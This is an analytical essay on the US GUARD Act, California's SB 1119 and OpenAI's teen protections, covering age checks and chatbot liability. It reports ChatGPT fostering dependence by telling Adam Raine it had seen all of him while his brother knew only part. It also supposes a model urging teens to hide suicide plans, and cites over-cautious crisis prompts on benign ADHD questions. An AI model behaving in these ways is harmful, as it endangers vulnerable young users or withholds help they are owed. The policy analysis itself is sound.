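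Raine's written answers contain the best reply to the argument for parental choice. He called it offensive and ineffective to shift responsibility to parents for a product that endangers its users. He and his wife had thought ChatGPT was a homework helper, so they would presumably have signed a consent form. Yet he also wrote that if there had been "any warning or oversight at all", they would never have let Adam use it. That implies well-informed parents can make the decision, which is close to ITIF's view.

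### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI wants to keep teenagers on ChatGPT but change how it treats them. In November 2025, shortly after Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, the company published a teen safety blueprint. In it, OpenAI asked AI companies to identify teenage users and treat anyone whose age was in doubt as under 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards*. OpenAI also called for parental controls, features based on research about teenagers, and policies against depicting suicide or encouraging dangerous stunts. Axios described the blueprint as an attempt to get ahead of criticism and shape the rules. That seems right, though the motive doesn't make the proposals bad.

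Raine cited *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler, who reported in October 2025 that he had bypassed ChatGPT's early parental controls within minutes. That was one journalist's test of a new feature, and OpenAI has changed a good deal since. The controls now let parents manage key settings and receive notifications in high-risk situations, but only if they have set up the controls.

ChatGPT for Teens, launched in the summer of 2026, depends less on parents. OpenAI applies it automatically when a user gives an age between 13 and 17 or its system estimates that the user is under 18, and the user can't turn it off. In a letter to California's governor, OpenAI (2026) listed stronger protections on self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content, along with break reminders, Quiet Hours and study tools. OpenAI's rules for under-18s prohibit ChatGPT from engaging romantically with users, encouraging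 emotional dependence, or claiming to be human or sentient.

If ChatGPT follows those rules, it would avoid much of the reported text's definition. The rules would exclude Carla's boyfriend and most of what the bill means by affection. But they don't prevent Ben from making emotional disclosures, and ChatGPT for Teens includes memory. In *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety*, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, argues that memory helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns and apply safeguards consistently. Her argument is reasonable, but memory also makes a relationship look "sustained". She adds that in any given week, almost nine in ten of ChatGPT's teenage users go to it to learn, look things up, build skills or get work done. That figure doesn't measure how many of them also go to it for comfort.

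### California's middle course

O'Leary was writing in support of SB 1119, a California bill that regulates minors' use of companion chatbots without banning it. The bill passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Its official short name is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and his parents called it "a serious and much needed step forward". They evidently think a law that stops short of a ban is worth having, though they could consistently support a federal ban as well.

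The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies to determine users' ages or give everyone most of the protections meant for children. They must assess the risks of new chatbots and submit to independent audits. From 1 July 2027, the default limits for minors will be one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change them. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, or claiming to understand the child through a special relationship. ChatGPT told Adam that his brother knew only part of him, while it had seen everything, which closely fits the last of these.

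When a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the law requires the company either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or to give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. This is looser than Lecher's description, which said companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. A company could comply without telling a parent before any harm occurs. If it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable.

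California's approach would suit Ben better than either outcome under the GUARD Act. He could keep talking to ChatGPT within the time limits, and because he is 16, it could remember earlier conversations by default if OpenAI had effective safeguards against memory making things worse. But OpenAI would have to take reasonable measures to stop ChatGPT from making itself his main source of comfort. Such measures are unproven in long conversations, where ChatGPT's safeguards failed in Adam's case.

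OpenAI came to this position gradually. Its lobbyists had opposed a similar bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. In January 2026 the two organisations proposed a joint ballot measure, which Common Sense Media (2026) said would require age assurance and prevent manipulation through emotional dependency. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), they halted the effort after other child-safety advocates criticised the measure and the process, and legislators built on its framework.

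Late amendments to SB 1119 narrowed the situations in which families can sue. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that it was unclear whether Altman had played any part in the changes. OpenAI's support is still meaningful because the law imposes real costs on the company, but the version it supported carries less legal exposure than an earlier draft.

Neither O'Leary's post nor the letter mentions the GUARD Act, though their case for teenagers' access is hard to reconcile with a ban. They could also cause difficulty for OpenAI if the bill passes, because the letter presents SB 1119, which applies only to "companion chatbots", as a law about ChatGPT. Route Fifty's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health* (2025) likewise described the state's earlier companion law, which uses the same definition, as covering ChatGPT. California's definition covers a chatbot that is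 *capable* of meeting a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. The GUARD Act's reported text covers a chatbot only if it simulates such a relationship or an emotional interaction in practice. OpenAI could therefore accept that ChatGPT is a companion under California law and dispute that it is one under the GUARD Act, but it would have to explain the difference.

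## Age checks, notices and penalties: what OpenAI would have to change

The reported text would make OpenAI check users' ages only if ChatGPT, or some part of it, is an AI companion. Recent tests make it harder to rule out that it is. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes more than 4,000 prompts, about half sent before the teenage version launched in August 2026 and half after. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play. But when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as the partner. When another tester admitted to a crush, it turned down the romance and offered to "keep chatting in a friendly way".

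### Accounts, from first use to re-verification

ChatGPT currently works without an account, though according to OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page*, logged-out visitors can have only one conversation at a time and lose it when the session ends. The bill would require an account for any companion. If all of ChatGPT counted as a companion, logged-out use would end in the United States. If only a feature such as saved role-play characters counted, OpenAI could require a login for that feature and leave the rest open. OpenAI has a decent argument for keeping logged-out chats, because a conversation that disappears is a poor basis for a sustained relationship. But OpenAI also knows least about who is typing in those chats. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, asked how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age.

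The bill would freeze existing companion accounts, which is almost the reverse of OpenAI's current practice. When OpenAI's system flags a user as possibly under 18, the account stays active with extra protections, and an adult flagged by mistake can correct the error whenever they like. The reported text makes no exception for adults who have already proved their age. OpenAI could probably restore their accounts at once based on the earlier check, but everyone else would need a new check. Some accounts can't get one now. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the mobile apps show some users a "Verify age" option that doesn't work for them.

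Under the GUARD Act, new users would have to prove their age before using ChatGPT. ChatGPT currently asks them how old they are, but Common Sense Media's testers never had to support their answers with a document or an outside check. The bill would not allow an age check that relies solely on a user's stated birth date or a promise that the user isn't a minor.

OpenAI would also have to re-verify accounts periodically, presumably because a parent might hand a verified account to a child. OpenAI currently promises to stop estimating a user's age once the user passes a check. The bill sets no interval for repeat checks, so OpenAI could try to make them rare.

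### How OpenAI estimates age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. To estimate age, the system uses the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they are active, other patterns of use and how long the account has existed. It can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up. When the prediction is uncertain, OpenAI applies the teenage protections, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026).

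An adult whom the system wrongly flags as a minor can appeal through Persona, an outside identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. OpenAI says Persona deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. The reported text would let OpenAI keep using a contractor like Persona but would hold OpenAI responsible for any failure. It would also bar contractors closely tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

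OpenAI gave no error rate when it announced the system. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that it had at one point mistaken minors for adults about 12% of the time. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which relayed the figure, put ChatGPT's teenage users at around 100 million a week. If that rate held for all of them, the system would treat about 12 million as adults. OpenAI told the *Journal* that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. The 12% doesn't include adults mistaken for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults who were stuck in teen mode and thought that proving their age would invade their privacy.

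Common Sense Media got a worse result. Its testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds' and then wrote as young teenagers, sending about 1,000 prompts over seven days about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. OpenAI never moved any of the accounts to the teenage version, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The test used too few accounts to establish an error rate, and the system may need more than a week to change its estimate of a user's age. But a user who says he is 13 is among the easiest cases, and a system that errs on the side of caution should have treated him as a teenager.

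### Whether a prediction is proof

The reported text allows methods that can determine "with reasonable certainty" whether a user is an adult. Its examples include a verified identity document and age information from a bank, an operating system or an app store. Information from those sources counts only if it is based on an identity document that the user once provided to them. The text also allows "any other commercially reasonable method that can determine whether a user is an adult".

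OpenAI could argue that age prediction belongs in that last category. The text doesn't require certainty, allows companies to combine methods, and drops the introduced version's requirement that such methods work "reliably and accurately". But every named example depends on a document, and courts often use the examples in a list to interpret the general words at the end. Built In's *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* objects that judging someone likely to be an adult isn't the same as knowing it. If a court applied that distinction strictly, a selfie check that estimates age from a face might not qualify either.

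The bill requires verification when a user creates an account, but a new account has no history of topics or active hours that OpenAI could use to predict the user's age. OpenAI might persuade a court that years of ordinary adult use are good evidence for an old account, but it would still need another method for new users. Data from a phone's operating system or app store might be the least intrusive option, if Apple or Google had checked a document and was willing to share the result. Someone using ChatGPT in a web browser might have no such record.

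### An invented million accounts

Suppose OpenAI has 1,000,000 companion accounts, 100,000 of them held by minors, and that its system catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults as minors. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's real ones may be better or worse.

| | Flagged as under 18 | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Minors | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
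| Total | 135,000 | 865,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system misses 10,000 minors and sends 45,000 adults to an identity check. It classifies 95% of adults correctly, but one in three flagged users is still an adult because there are nine times as many adults as minors. If the law required a document from everyone, 900,000 adults would have to provide one instead of 45,000. Prediction appeals to OpenAI and most of its users because it spares most adults this check, but it fails to identify the 10,000 minors.

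The bill's ban applies only once the company's own age check "determines that an individual is a minor", which it did not do for those 10,000 minors. OpenAI would therefore not owe the maximum penalty of $250,000 for each of them, or $2.5 billion in total. The missed minors would instead be evidence about whether the age check was reasonable. A court might accept a 10% miss rate if better methods were unavailable or very intrusive, but might not if an inexpensive document check would have caught most of the missed minors.

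If the process was unreasonable, OpenAI's exposure could be far more or far less than $2.5 billion. The duty to verify covers adults' accounts as well as minors', so the government could argue for a million violations, with a theoretical maximum of $250 billion. OpenAI could answer that adopting one bad process was a single violation. The U.S. Senate text says only that "each violation" is "a separate violation", which doesn't settle how to count them.

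The 90,000 minors the system identifies could be a more immediate problem for OpenAI. If the system's prediction counts as a determination under the bill, OpenAI would have to bar them from the companion. Moving them to ChatGPT for Teens, as it does today, would comply with the ban only if the teenage version were not itself a companion.

### Notices for every user

Even if no part of ChatGPT counts as a companion under the GUARD Act, OpenAI would have to change how every conversation begins. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promises "product cues that consistently identify ChatGPT as AI", but only for the teenage version. The reported text of the Act requires a clear and conspicuous notice for every user, including adults and people without accounts.

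The recurring notice that ChatGPT doesn't provide medical, psychological or other professional services is more awkward, because users who get answers to health questions could reasonably wonder what it means. In one of Common Sense Media's tests, a 13-year-old persona asked why she had got her period. ChatGPT suggested a paediatrician, then asked for her age at her first period so it could say whether that was within the usual range. The bill would allow this exchange as long as the notice appeared and ChatGPT didn't pose as a doctor.

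The bill doesn't require break reminders, but it does require notices at "reasonably regular intervals", and OpenAI's current reminder schedule would hardly meet that standard. Common Sense Media saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in conversations of more than 150 messages. It saw none in three-hour sessions split across several chats. But notices that appear too often, such as with every algebra problem, could go unread. The same testers found that ChatGPT offered crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that needed none, and they worried that teenagers would stop reading these messages.

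A smaller problem is that the ban on presenting a chatbot as a licensed professional has no exception for fiction, so ChatGPT might refuse to play a psychiatrist for a trainee who wants to practice. A court would probably not treat obvious role-play as a false claim, but OpenAI has little reason to test that in court.

### What OpenAI would have to know about suicide

The suicide offence requires more than a chatbot that handles a crisis badly. It concerns what ChatGPT does to minors and what OpenAI knows about that. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning describes what users write, so it wouldn't prove the offence.

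In tests of ChatGPT's replies, child psychiatrists working with Common Sense Media identified 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource. On accounts registered to 13-year-olds, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% before the launch of ChatGPT's teenage version to 23% after it. The share that offered any resource, including a doctor or therapist, fell from 77% to 74%, while the share that encouraged involving a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teenage version may not explain these changes. OpenAI saw a draft before publication, so it knew of the findings. But leaving out a hotline number isn't soliciting suicide, and the reviewers judged much of the advice clinically sound.

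A log like Adam Raine's would be much stronger evidence. Suppose OpenAI's own tests showed that a model still urged some teenagers to hide their suicide plans and offered to draft their notes. If the company released the model unchanged, a prosecutor could make a serious case for reckless disregard. In criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A company that found the failure, fixed it and tested again would have a good defence.

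Knowledge is harder to judge when a model almost never fails. With more than a billion weekly users, OpenAI can be nearly certain that at least one reply will be terrible, even if it can't predict which. If that counted as knowledge, no company could offer minors a general-purpose chatbot without risking penalties. The bill leaves courts to decide where the line is, and they would probably require awareness of something more specific, such as a known way around a safeguard.

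This gives companies an incentive not to look for problems, and critics could fairly object to that. The incentive is weaker than it seems, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. OpenAI would also find it hard to stop looking, because it has already added evaluations of under-18 safety to the public reports on its models.

### Adult mode

How much the sexual-content offence would affect OpenAI depends largely on whether it ever lets adults use ChatGPT for erotica. Altman announced the idea in October 2025. OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" at the start of 2026, then postponed it more than once. The plan allowed explicit text but not explicit images, audio or video. According to Engadget's account of the *Journal*'s reporting, all eight members of OpenAI's council on wellbeing and AI warned that the mode could lead to unhealthy dependence and that minors would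 almost certainly get access.

In March 2026 OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from those groups. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment first. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that the plan still had no launch date in September and that ChatGPT's limits on erotica remained in force.

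Keeping adult mode to text wouldn't have avoided the offence, which covers a chatbot that "erotically describes" sexually explicit conduct to minors. Reckless disregard would also be easier to prove here than in a suicide case, because the product would be designed to produce erotica and only the user's age would be in doubt. A company that had measured a 12% miss rate, been told by its own advisers that minors would get in, and launched anyway would struggle to claim it was unaware of the risk. OpenAI would therefore be wise to require real proof of age for adult mode, even though the reported text doesn't expressly require it for a chatbot that isn't a companion.

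### Privacy

The reported text would limit what age-check data OpenAI and its contractors could collect and share. It would also require them to encrypt the data in transit and keep it no longer than reasonably necessary. OpenAI's arrangement with Persona already meets much of this, but it might have to change in one respect, because Persona may send OpenAI a user's date of birth when confirmation that the user is an adult would be enough. Read literally, the ban on sharing would stop Persona from sending even that confirmation, but this would make the bill's permission to use contractors pointless.

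These limits are worthwhile, but they don't answer the whole objection. A company can follow every rule and still suffer a breach. Discord, a chat service, said in October 2025 that hackers who attacked one of its contractors may have seen identity photos of about 70,000 users. People also tell ChatGPT things they wouldn't say under their own names, and some would stop if they had to show a passport first, with no way of knowing whether the company had deleted its copy.

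Age prediction also intrudes on privacy, which critics of identity checks should take into account. It spares most users from showing documents, but it continually analyses what they discuss and when they are awake. Users can opt out only by verifying their age with Persona, where that option is available. Which method is more intrusive is partly a matter of taste.

### Free speech after the Texas ruling

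In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law that requires many pornographic websites to verify that visitors are adults. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that minors have no constitutional right to sexual material that is obscene for them, and that a state may use ordinary means, including age checks, to keep it from them. The majority found that the law burdened adults only incidentally, so it applied intermediate scrutiny, a fairly forgiving test. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the law directly burdened speech adults have a right to see and should have faced strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

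The ruling would best support a law requiring age checks for adult mode, since erotica is close to what Texas regulated. But the GUARD Act requires age checks only for companions, and its definition of a companion doesn't mention sex. The definition refers to affection, emotional disclosures and fictional characters, none of which is obscene for a 16-year-old. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that the state could not create a new category of speech to keep from children. A boy who wants to talk to a companion about his dead grandmother has a stronger legal claim than one who wants to buy a violent game.

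Age checks for social media are a closer comparison than age checks for pornography. In August 2025, Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had joined the *Paxton* majority, wrote that a Mississippi law requiring age verification and parental consent on social media was likely unconstitutional, but he agreed to leave it in force while the case continued.

The bill's defenders can reply that it regulates a product that imitates a relationship, and that software has no ideas of its own to express. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, the trial judge in Megan Garcia's case, declined to hold at that early stage that Character.AI's output was speech. That decision by a single trial judge left the question open. It also didn't settle the users' own rights, which include receiving information as well as speaking.

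If a court applied strict scrutiny, the government would have to show that it had a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to achieve its aim. The bill's findings call the protection of children a "compelling governmental interest", and few judges would disagree. The second requirement would be harder to meet. OpenAI could offer ChatGPT for Teens as a less restrictive alternative, and the government could cite Common Sense Media's tests of it in response. OpenAI could also cite California's law, but that law's time limits don't begin until July 2027, so a court might have to rule before anyone knew how well they worked.
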